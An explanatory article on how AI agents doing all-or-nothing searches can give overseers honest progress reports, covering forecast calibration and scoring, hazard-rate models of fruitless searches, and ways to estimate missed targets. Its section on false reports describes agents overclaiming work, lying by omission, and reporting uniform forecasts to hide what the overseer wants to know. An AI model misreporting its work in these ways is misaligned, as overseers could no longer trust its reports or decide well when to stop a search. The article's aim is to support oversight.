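# Honest progress reports from AI agents on search tasks that either succeed or fail

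## What progress can mean when only success counts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return. Some tasks are all-or-nothing, meaning that partial work earns no credit. Searches are often like this. An agent looking for a proof, a bug or a document either finds it or runs out of time or money. The overseer is the person or system that assigns the search, reads the agent's reports and decides whether to continue. A progress report is anything the agent states, during the work or afterwards, about what it has done, how far it has got or how likely it is to succeed. Overseers need these reports most in the middle of a search, when they have no result to inspect and the search is still using up money.

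Three searches serve as running examples. In the first, an agent tries to settle an open mathematical conjecture by writing a proof in Lean. In the second, an agent reads and runs a program's source code to find a bug an attacker could exploit. In the third, an agent looks for a published paper that already settles a question.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. The user writes both a theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a component called the kernel checks that the proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. While drafting, the user can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and continue with the rest of the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals any "sorry" in its proof or in the theorems it uses. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated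 proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and it recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for any proof that may be malicious. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then builds the agent's file in a sandbox, confirms that the agent proved exactly that statement with the same definitions, and runs the proof through the kernel again. Neither tool can check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant to ask.

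### Why there is no running score

Many other long tasks have a running score. Engineers training a neural network watch its error on test examples fall, and a programmer who began with forty failing tests can report that thirty-one now pass. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a geometric example from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Every valid packing has a size, so the system can rank any two candidates and an overseer can watch the best size shrink. The best packing found so far is still useful if the budget runs out early.

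A failed proof of a conjecture has no numerical measure of how close it came. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, the agent must prove the conjecture or its negation, and a file that does neither scores zero even if it contains the key idea. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks likewise grade each answer as strictly right or wrong. Developers get a continuous score by averaging over many problems. An overseer can use that average as a base rate, the share of comparable attempts that succeed, but it does not change during a particular search.

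### Four kinds of claim

Without a score, an agent can still make four kinds of claim about its progress, and it matters which one the overseer is reading.

Effort spent is the easiest measure of progress to check. The system that runs the agent meters the dollars, hours and tool calls it uses, so the overseer need not ask. A count of ideas is harder to check. "I tried six approaches" is true only if the six differ in substance, and somebody who knows the subject has to read them to find out. Effort also has no fixed relation to how close the agent is to succeeding, because an agent can spend its whole budget on a route that was never going to work.

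Coverage is the share of the search space that the agent has examined, so measuring it requires knowing the size of that space. In a bug hunt through a repository of 300 files, the size is known, and the transcript (the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) shows which files reached the agent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage this way. Even then, an agent can open a file without reading it, or read it without noticing the bug. In a literature search, the overseer can count the papers the agent opened but has no list of all the papers that might hold the answer. Coverage is even harder to measure in a proof search, because nobody has a catalogue of possible arguments.

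An agent can also report the stage it has reached. Suppose the proof agent splits its theorem into ten lemmas, proves nine and leaves "sorry" in the tenth. The Lean kernel can confirm the nine proofs and that the theorem follows from all ten lemmas. So "nine of ten lemmas done" is true, and anyone with a copy of the file can check it. But the tenth lemma may be a routine exercise or the original conjecture in different words, and the kernel doesn't measure difficulty. Bug hunts have firmer stages (a suspicious line, a crash, a crash that the attacker controls, a working exploit). Another researcher can reproduce most of them, but that doesn't show whether the next stage is within reach.

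A success forecast is a stated probability that the search will succeed, or has succeeded, within a given budget. The forecast needs a budget because "I will find it eventually" can never be proved wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) write the forecast as P(agent succeeds on task *t* | *I*), where *I* is the information available at the time, which may be the task description alone, a partial record of the work, or a finished solution. The same search can therefore have different but equally reasonable forecasts at different times.

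A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was accurate. An overseer can check forecasts only by logging many of them with their outcomes, and that log can easily end up incomplete. If the overseer abandons every search with a low forecast, nobody learns how many of those searches would have succeeded.

"Nearly there" can mislead because it describes the stage a search has reached and also implies that the search will probably succeed. The overseer may be able to confirm the stage and then, without noticing, accept the forecast on trust.

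### The asymmetry of checking

A successful search produces something other people can test, often with far less effort than it took to find. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification and gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking a Lean proof is almost mechanical, except for working out what the statement means.

Bugs vary more in how easily they can be confirmed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, focused one bug hunt on memory-corruption flaws because they were relatively easy to validate. Such a flaw either crashes the program or sets off an address sanitizer, a tool that catches illegal memory accesses even when the program survives them, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported a flaw in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes of exploration, an Anthropic researcher confirmed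 it on a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two colleagues confirmed it again. By the time they had validated and filed that one bug, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Even easy checks can therefore pile up, and someone also has to decide which crashes are dangerous, since many are not.

An unfinished search leaves no proof to check. One example is enough to show that a proof exists, but showing that none exists means ruling out every candidate. Checking them one by one is infeasible, since an alphabet of a hundred symbols allows 100^1000, or 10^2000, possible Lean files only a thousand characters long. Sometimes a Lean proof of the conjecture's negation can support the claim that no proof exists, and it is as easy to check as a proof of the conjecture. But some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms, in which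 case the agent is searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

"No such paper exists" has no positive counterpart. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. They explain that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The longest and hardest part of their project was working out whether the candidate solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point they counted nine new solutions that the agent had found on its own, but their final count was five. They call even the final classification an upper bound on novelty. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose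 authors seem not to have known that they were settling an Erdős problem, so a search for the problem by name would probably have missed it.

"Nothing found yet" seems a more modest claim, and the overseer can confirm it in a narrow sense by checking that the agent has submitted nothing. But the overseer usually also wants to know whether the agent searched properly and whether it found something without recognising it. To find out, the overseer has to read the transcript with enough skill to spot what the agent missed, which may take almost as much work as doing the search again.

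### False, miscalibrated and dishonest reports

Suppose the bug-hunting agent writes that it reviewed all 300 files, but its transcript shows that it reviewed only 240. This false report is an example of overclaiming, which means reporting work or a level of completion that the agent's own record contradicts. Smyth and colleagues chose a similar definition because it doesn't require guessing the agent's intent.

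*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. If the belief itself is wrong, the statement is inaccurate rather than a lie. An agent that wrongly reports checking every file would be inaccurate if it lost track because the early steps had dropped out of its working memory, and lying if it knew it had missed sixty. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it neutral questions, without any pressure to lie, and look for consistent answers. This works for factual questions such as the capital of France, but much less well for "am I close to a proof?", because an agent may have no settled view on that. The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission, so an agent would pass if it truthfully reported finding no flaws in the login code but didn't mention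 the files it never opened.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Looking inside the model helps somewhat. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of forecasting models, and the classifiers' probabilities matched outcomes better than the models' stated confidence did. The models evidently carried information that their stated confidence left out. It is much less clear whether that information amounts to a belief, or whether leaving it out amounts to a lie.

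An overseer may find the idea of a negligent falsehood more useful. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines it as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have understood this. If the agent that claimed 300 files still had its tool calls available, it could have counted them, so its claim was negligent whatever it believed.

Miscalibration is a property of a series of forecasts. An agent that says 70% before every search and succeeds in a third of them is miscalibrated, even though each forecast may have been sincere and no single failure proves a forecast wrong. A well-calibrated agent can also mislead its overseer. It could privately rate one search at 10% and another at 70%, report 40% for both, and come out well calibrated while hiding the difference its overseer wanted to know about.

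### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the forecasts of 70% come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. The table shows three invented sets of forecasts for the same ten searches, four of which succeed.

| Search | Outcome | Flat | Inflated | Mixed |
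|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | found | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | found | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | found | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | found | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | not found | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 6 | not found | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 7 | not found | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 8 | not found | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 9 | not found | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | not found | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
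| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error groups similar forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In the inflated column, the four forecasts of 90% all came true, a gap of 0.10, and the six forecasts of 70% all failed, a gap of 0.70. The error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.46. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on the choice of bins. In this column, a single bin from 50% to 100% would lower the error to 0.38.

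The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An agent therefore does best to state its actual estimate, and statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Expected calibration error lacks this property, because a forecaster can push it towards zero by always forecasting the base rate, as in the flat column.

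AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn success had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs, and with the mixed forecasts the bet wins on 17 of them, for an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so raising them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

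The flat forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help an overseer decide which searches to stop. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this combination of zero calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5 as a degenerate case. The inflated forecasts have the worst Brier score in the table but separate success from failure perfectly. An overseer who had seen enough of them would learn to continue searches at 90% and stop those at 70%, but a new overseer would continue all ten.

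Ten forecasts are too few to rely on. If search 4 had failed, the AUROC of the mixed forecasts would have been 0.86. When successes are rare, the Brier score barely separates a sensible forecast from one that rules out success. If two searches in a hundred succeed, an agent that always says 2% scores 0.0196 and one that always says 0% scores 0.0200. An overseer also cannot look these figures up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

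## What an unsuccessful search tells you: probability models

An unsuccessful search so far can raise the chance of success in the next hour, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the search works. Statisticians call the chance of success in the next unit of effort, given no success so far, the hazard rate. A report that a search is "60% done" suggests that the hazard rate is rising and the search will end soon, which is true of some searches but not of many others.

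### A finite space, searched without repetition

Suppose exactly one of a repository's 300 files contains a bug, every file is equally likely to contain it, and the agent always recognises the bug when it reads the right file. The first file has a 1 in 300 chance of containing the bug. After the agent has read 180 files without finding it, 120 equally likely files remain, so the next has a 1 in 120 chance. The agent can then accurately report "60% done" in every sense that matters to an overseer, because it has covered 60% of the files, had a 60% chance at the start of finding the bug by this point, and needs to read at most 120 more files.

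Software testers would like to be in this position. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, imagine sorting all of a program's possible inputs into groups in which either every input triggers the same error or none triggers an error. A tester who tries one input from each group discovers new groups at a steady rate and can state what share of all inputs lies in the groups tested so far. The analysis assumes that the set of inputs is finite and that an input that triggers an error does so every time. It also assumes that the tester knows the groups, which real testers can only approximate.

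The 300-file example also assumed that the bug exists. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) drops that assumption in a puzzle about a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold the letter. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the puzzle by adding two imaginary locked drawers to stand for "somewhere else", which makes ten equally likely places. After *n* empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − *n*)/(10 − *n*), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − *n*). After seven empty drawers, the first chance has fallen from 80% to 33%, and the second has risen from 10% to 33%.

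An agent in this situation could truthfully report that its chances of success in the next drawer are rising, or that its chances in the desk as a whole are falling. People find this hard. Falk and colleagues tested 61 students, of whom only 12 got both directions right and none got the numbers right. On two-thirds of the answer sheets, the student held one of the two probabilities constant, as though it were a property of the desk. An overseer who received both forecasts might well think one of them was a mistake.

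The rising chance of success in the next drawer matters when deciding whether to stop. If the first drawer was worth opening for its 10% chance, the eighth is worth opening for its 33% chance. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) reaches a similar result in a model of research with several different projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so.

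### Independent attempts

An agent can also search by making a fresh attempt each time and learning nothing from the failures. For example, it might repeatedly ask a language model for a complete proof and check each one in Lean. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. However many attempts have failed, the hazard rate is still *p* and the expected number of further attempts needed is still 1/*p*.

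With *p* at 2%, the expected wait is 50 attempts at the start and still 50 more after 45 failures. An agent that has failed 45 times would therefore be wrong to call its search 60% done, even though its initial chance of success within 45 attempts was 60%. The chance of success within a fixed budget does fall as attempts fail. With 100 attempts allowed, it is 87% at the start and 55% after 60 failures, purely because only 40 attempts are left.

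Random software testing is similar, since a tester who picks inputs at random will hit some groups of inputs many times and others never. It can still be better than systematic testing, because it spends no time analysing the program. Böhme and Paul calculate that if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to cover 90% of a program's inputs faster. So an overseer may have good reason to choose a search whose elapsed time doesn't indicate when it will end.

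### A target that may be out of reach

An agent may be unable to prove an open conjecture, however long it searches. Economists have a standard model for such projects, which *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) uses to study teams. In this model, a project is either worthless or pays off after a random time with a constant hazard rate. Nobody can directly observe which kind it is, but a long wait without a payoff is evidence that it is worthless.

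Let *p*₀ be the prior probability that a proof is within reach, and let λ be the hazard rate if it is, so that the mean time to find it is 1/λ. An agent can spend *t* fruitless hours in two ways. Either a proof is within reach and the agent has been unlucky, which has probability *p*₀e^(−λ*t*), or it is out of reach, which has probability 1 − *p*₀. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

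*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−λ*t*) / (*p*₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*₀)

Suppose the prior probability that a proof is within reach is 40%, and the mean time to find one that is within reach is 50 hours. After 100 hours without success, the exponential factor is e^(−2) = 0.135, and the formula gives 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.6), or 8.3%. If a proof is within reach, the agent has an 18.1% chance of finding it in any ten-hour stretch. The chance of finding a proof in the next ten hours is therefore 40% × 18.1% = 7.3% at the start and 8.3% × 18.1% = 1.5% after 100 hours.

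The table compares these figures with those for an agent that also starts at 40% but expects a proof within reach to take 200 hours on average.

| Fruitless hours | Within reach (mean 50 hours) | Success in next 10 hours | Within reach (mean 200 hours) | Success in next 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 7.3% | 40% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 3.6% | 34% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 1.5% | 29% | 1.4% |
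| 200 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 20% | 1.0% |

After 100 hours, the two agents give almost the same forecast for the next ten hours, but one considers a proof very unlikely while the other still gives it a 29% chance. An overseer who asks only for the short-term forecast would miss this disagreement.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the same update to an agent that is missing a requirement for its task and can search for it again or ask a person. Each search succeeds with probability α if the requirement is recoverable, so after *k* failures the factor (1 − α)^*k* replaces e^(−λ*t*). The paper proves that if the prior probability of recoverability is below 100%, the chance of success on the next search never rises as failures accumulate and tends to zero. An agent that is certain the requirement is recoverable treats its searches as independent attempts, so no number of failures will lower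 its forecast.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The forecast can fall in much the same way when success is possible but nobody knows how hard the problem is. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all *k* attempts failed fell exponentially with *k*, as expected for independent attempts. Averaged over all the problems, that chance fell far more slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) for some constant *b*.

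Both can be true because the problems differ in difficulty. The model soon solves the easy ones, so the problems left after many attempts are mostly those it has a tiny chance of solving on each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the slow decline appears when the set contains enough such problems and, under mild conditions, only then. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law from a spread of difficulties.

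So a problem drawn from such a set and still unsolved after *k* attempts has only about a *b*/*k* chance of being solved on the next one. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the exact chance is 1/(*k* + 2), which falls to 1% after 98 failures. In that case, the agent needs about as many more attempts as it has already made to have an even chance of success. The agent should keep lowering its estimate because it has to infer *p* from its failures, even though the problem hasn't changed. If it knew *p*, its forecast would stay the same.

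This evidence still counts after an agent changes approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models an agent that can try many approaches to one problem. Failure on one approach is also evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the remaining approaches less likely to succeed. One of the paper's examples uses success rates of 3 per unit of time for a valid approach to an easy problem and 0.05 for a hard one. At those rates, the probability that a valid approach fails for one unit of time is 5% if the problem is easy and 95% if it is hard. An agent that reports "six approaches ruled out" may therefore have learned more about how hard the problem is than about how many approaches remain.

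### When the agent can miss what it is looking for

A searcher can look in the right place and still miss the target. Bayesian search theory, which grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, accounts for this. The planner divides the search area into cells, gives each a prior probability of holding the target, and estimates the detection probability *d*, the chance that searching a cell finds the target if it is there. If a search of a cell fails, the planner multiplies that cell's probability by 1 − *d* and rescales the probabilities of all the cells so that they add up to one.

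Suppose the target is in one of 1,000 equally likely cells, and an agent that searches the right cell has a 0.8 probability of detecting it. The agent searches 600 cells and finds nothing. Before the search, the probability that the target was in those cells and the agent would miss it was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that it was in the other 400 was 0.4. After the failed search, the chance that the target is in the searched cells is therefore 0.12/0.52, or 23%. "60% done" is true of coverage, but at the start the agent had only a 48% chance of finding the target in the first 600 cells, and it now has a 62% chance of finding it in the remaining 400.

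The hazard rate rises during the first pass, from 0.08% for the first cell to 0.40% for the last. If that pass doesn't find the target, every cell is again equally likely to contain it, and the hazard rate drops back to 0.08%. The expected remaining search is then as long as it was at the start, even though the agent has covered 100% of the cells.

*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes how police teams looking for a lost person also assign a probability to the person being outside the search area. If the target has only a 50% chance of being in the 1,000 cells, searching 600 of them without success lowers that chance to 34%, and searching all of them without success lowers it to 17%. An agent could use this kind of calculation to support a report of "probably no such bug" if it had a defensible figure for the detection probability. A later section covers ways to estimate that figure.

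### The search for Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. In July 2010, after several failed searches, the French accident investigators (the BEA) asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck might lie. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains how the analysts did it.

The wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. The analysts combined three scenarios for where it lay inside that circle. One made every point equally likely, one used data from nine earlier accidents to favour points near the last known position, and one traced recovered bodies backwards through estimated winds and currents. They used their judgement to weight the scenarios at 35%, 35% and 30%, and drew 75,000 possible wreck locations from the mixture. For each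 failed search, they then multiplied each location's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the location weights.

| Failed search | Chance of a miss if the wreck was there |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris, June 2009 | 0.7 + 0.3 × the calculated chance |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June and July 2009 | 0.23 within 1,730 metres of a ship's path |
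| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.1 in the searched rectangle |
| Sonar, April and May 2010 | 0.1 in the searched regions |

The first row reflects the analysts' suspicion that the search had been ineffective for reasons they didn't know. They gave this a 70% probability because they thought aircraft were very unlikely to fly over the area for almost six days without seeing any debris.

To get the 0.23 for the beacons, the analysts first capped the sensors' detection probability at 90%, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They gave each of the two beacons an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The ships then had a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, and a 72% chance if they survived or failed together. The analysts gave more weight to the second case and settled on 77%, which leaves a 0.23 probability of hearing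 neither.

They still doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map on the assumption that neither had. The month of listening was then no evidence at all. The first map guided the 2011 search, which began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, in an area where the ships had listened thoroughly. On the second map, the wreck lies in a region of high probability. When the investigators connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

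*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) notes that searchers who believed the area had been ruled out would never have found the wreck there. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) agrees that the ships had covered the site, and adds that they would very probably have heard working beacons. Stone and colleagues say that the lack of a Bayesian plan in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. They drew the map themselves, so this is not an independent judgment, and one success can't show how often the method works. Still, the case shows that a search can depend heavily on a detection probability that everyone has to guess.

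The analysts' figures also imply that if the wreck was within range, the silence made it about 70% likely that both beacons were dead. Another month of listening would then have been nearly useless. A second reading can be just as unhelpful to an agent hunting for bugs. If each reading catches 80% of bugs, two readings miss 4% when the misses are independent, but 20%, the same as one reading, when the misses are all of a kind that the model can't recognise.

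The map can also be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) distinguishes the searcher's own probability of having found the target, which averages over all the places it might be, from the true probability, which depends only on where it is. Suppose the target is in one of two places, with probabilities 80% and 20%, and that effort *y* in the right place finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*y*). The plan that looks best to the searcher at every moment spends the first 1.39 units of effort entirely in the likelier place. The searcher's own probability of having found the target is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The true probability is 75% if the target is in that place and zero if it is in the other. Both probabilities approach 100% in a long enough search, as long as the map includes the target's actual location, but an overseer with a limited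 budget can't count on the search running that long.

### Searches that get stuck

Some of the clearest measurements of search times come from solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of constraints. Many solvers fix one variable at a time and backtrack, or return to an earlier choice, when they reach a contradiction. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, added some randomness to the order of choices and ran such solvers thousands of times on the same problem. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were still unfinished after a million. So a quarter of the runs that passed 1,000 backtracks also passed a million.

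The space was finite, the solver never explored the same part twice, and a solution existed, so by the same reasoning as for the 300 files, the hazard rate should have risen. It fell because the order of search was far from arbitrary. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. After a bad early choice, the solver can spend an enormous time in a region with no solutions before it revisits that choice. The longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is to be stuck in such a region.

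Gomes and colleagues describe these running times with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the share of runs longer than *x* is about *Cx*^(−α). The hazard rate is then α/*x*, and a run that has reached *x* has an even chance of needing at least (2^(1/α) − 1)*x* more. They estimated α at 0.219 for the timetabling problem, which makes that additional time about 23*x*. For one solver on a logistics problem they estimated 0.67, which makes it about 1.8*x*. The pattern must end when a solver exhausts a finite search space, but runs rarely get that far.

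One remedy is to stop a run early and start again with different random choices. On a harder logistics problem, about 70% of single runs were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. With a restart every 16 backtracks, only about 5% of searches were unfinished after 5,000 backtracks in total. Each restart is independent of the last, so restarting turns a falling hazard rate into a roughly constant one.

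Not every search has heavy-tailed running times. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail when they ran Walksat on a logistics problem. Walksat makes local changes to a complete guess instead of building a solution step by step. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), a study of another local-search solver, the Weibull distribution fitted more of the running times than the lognormal did. A Weibull hazard rate can rise, fall or stay constant depending on one parameter, so knowing that running times follow a Weibull distribution isn't enough to tell whether an unfinished search becomes more or less likely to succeed soon as it continues. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports a problem on which restarts made every search method tested perform worse.

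These results can't show how often language-model agents get stuck. An agent that commits to an unhelpful lemma on the first day resembles a solver that made a bad early choice. If the resemblance holds, the many hours it has already spent on that route are a reason to expect many more. Restarting would free the agent from the lemma, but the failed hours would still be evidence that the problem is hard.

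### What the agent could truthfully report

The table gives a report that would be truthful under each model, using the figures above.

| Kind of search | A truthful report | What the agent must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Finite space, no repetition | "I have read 180 of 300 files. If the bug exists, the next file has a 1 in 120 chance." | The list is complete, all files are equally likely, and it would recognise the bug |
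| Finite space, imperfect detection | "I have searched 60% of the cells, and there is a 23% chance that I missed the target there." | The target is in the space and the detection probability is right |
| Independent attempts | "I have failed 45 times, and the next attempt has the same 2% chance as the first." | The success rate is known and stays the same |
| Target possibly out of reach | "I now give an 8.3% chance that a proof is within reach." | The prior and the mean time are right |
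| Heavy-tailed search | "Half of the runs that get this far need at least 1.8 times as long again." | Earlier runs on similar problems are a fair guide |

The agent usually can't tell from its own record which row applies, because a fruitless search looks much the same in all of them. Yet after 100 hours without success, its chance of finding the target in the next ten hours depends heavily on the row. If it is working through a finite list that takes 120 hours and certainly contains the target, the chance is 50%. If it makes independent attempts with a mean time to success of 50 hours, the chance is 18%. If it makes the same kind of attempts but began with only a 40% chance that the target was within reach, the chance is 1.5%.

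Records of comparable searches can help the overseer choose between these figures if they show what share of the searches that reached 100 hours without success went on to succeed in the next ten. Without such records, the agent can still state its assumptions with its forecast: "I found nothing in 100 hours. I started with a 40% chance that a proof was within reach and a mean time of 50 hours to find it, which gives a 1.5% chance of success in the next ten hours." An overseer who thinks the prior should have been 80% can redo the calculation and get 6.4%.

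## Estimating how much has been searched and how much remains

The analysts who looked for Flight 447 had to guess how often a sonar search would miss a wreck. The overseer of a bug hunt can measure how often the agent misses bugs by planting some in the code and counting how many it finds. Other estimates use patterns in what the agents have already found. All of these estimates extrapolate from found targets to undiscovered ones, so they fail when the two kinds differ.

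### Planted bugs and known papers

A seeded target is a bug, paper or other item that the overseer planted or already knew about and uses to test whether a search finds it. Suppose an overseer plants 20 bugs in a program without telling the agent, and the agent finds 12. The agent's detection probability is then about 12/20, or 60%. If it also finds 9 real bugs, the program probably had about 9/0.6 = 15 real bugs, so about 6 remain.

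The same figure can be used to estimate the chance that a real bug remains when the agent finds only planted bugs. Suppose the overseer thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of one real bug and a 50% chance of none. The probability that a bug existed and the agent would miss it was 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability that there was no bug was 0.5. The chance that a real bug remains is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. For a prior probability π and a detection probability *d*, this chance is π(1 − *d*)/(1 − π*d*).

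Twenty planted bugs give only a rough value for *d*. The 95% confidence interval for finding 12 out of 20 runs from 36% to 81%, so the chance that a bug remains could be from 16% to 39%. Finding 60 out of 100 would narrow the range for that chance to between 23% and 33%.

Planting that many bugs creates a different problem, because models find a smaller share of the bugs when a file contains more of them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. In C code, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities that were alone in a file, but only 46% when each file had nine. The models tended to report a few and stop. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) found a similar sharp drop in recall in a benchmark of 20,000 files. An overseer who planted nine bugs in every file would use the 46% rate and conclude that a lone real bug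 had a 35% chance of remaining, when the 94% rate would give a 5% chance.

Planted bugs can also be too easy to find, because the real bugs left in a mature program are the ones that earlier reviewers and tools missed. If the agent finds 60% of the planted bugs but would find only 20% of the real ones, the chance of a remaining bug is 44%, not 29%. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that bugs made by small automatic changes to a program's code resemble real ones in form and behaviour. This offers some reassurance about typical bugs, but less about the unusual ones that everybody has missed. The overseer should also find out why the agent missed a planted bug, since in one test by Smyth and colleagues the agent had never opened the files containing two of the planted defects.

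In a literature search, the overseer can test the agent with relevant papers that it already knows about and hasn't mentioned to the agent. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for ending literature searches, including one based on a method of this kind. The method needed 15 known papers to check that a search had found 80% of the relevant ones. A reviewer who started with none would have had to read about 300 randomly chosen abstracts to find them, and up to 1,800 in some fields. Known papers also tend to be easy to find, so they make a much easier test than something like the offhand remark that settled Erdős problem 1089.

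### Overlap between two searchers

An overseer who has no known items to plant can run two searches and compare the results. Suppose two agents look for relevant papers and return lists of 24 and 20, with 16 papers on both. The second agent found 16 of the first agent's 24 papers, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant papers, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 28 different papers between them, so the agents would have missed about 2.

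Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many of them reappear in a second catch. If the two lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and share *m*, the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 29.9 here.

Someone has to remove the wrong entries before applying the formula. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that if one list is complete and correct, wrong entries on the other inflate the estimate in exact proportion. If the first agent's 24 papers were all the relevant ones, and the 4 that only the second agent listed were irrelevant, the formula would still give an estimate of 30.

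The more serious problem is that the formula treats the two searches as independent. Two agents running on the same model will probably try similar search terms and miss similar papers. Suppose there are really 40 relevant papers, and 10 of them use terminology that the model doesn't connect with the question. The agents could return the same lists as before, and the estimate would still be 2 missed papers when the true number is 12.

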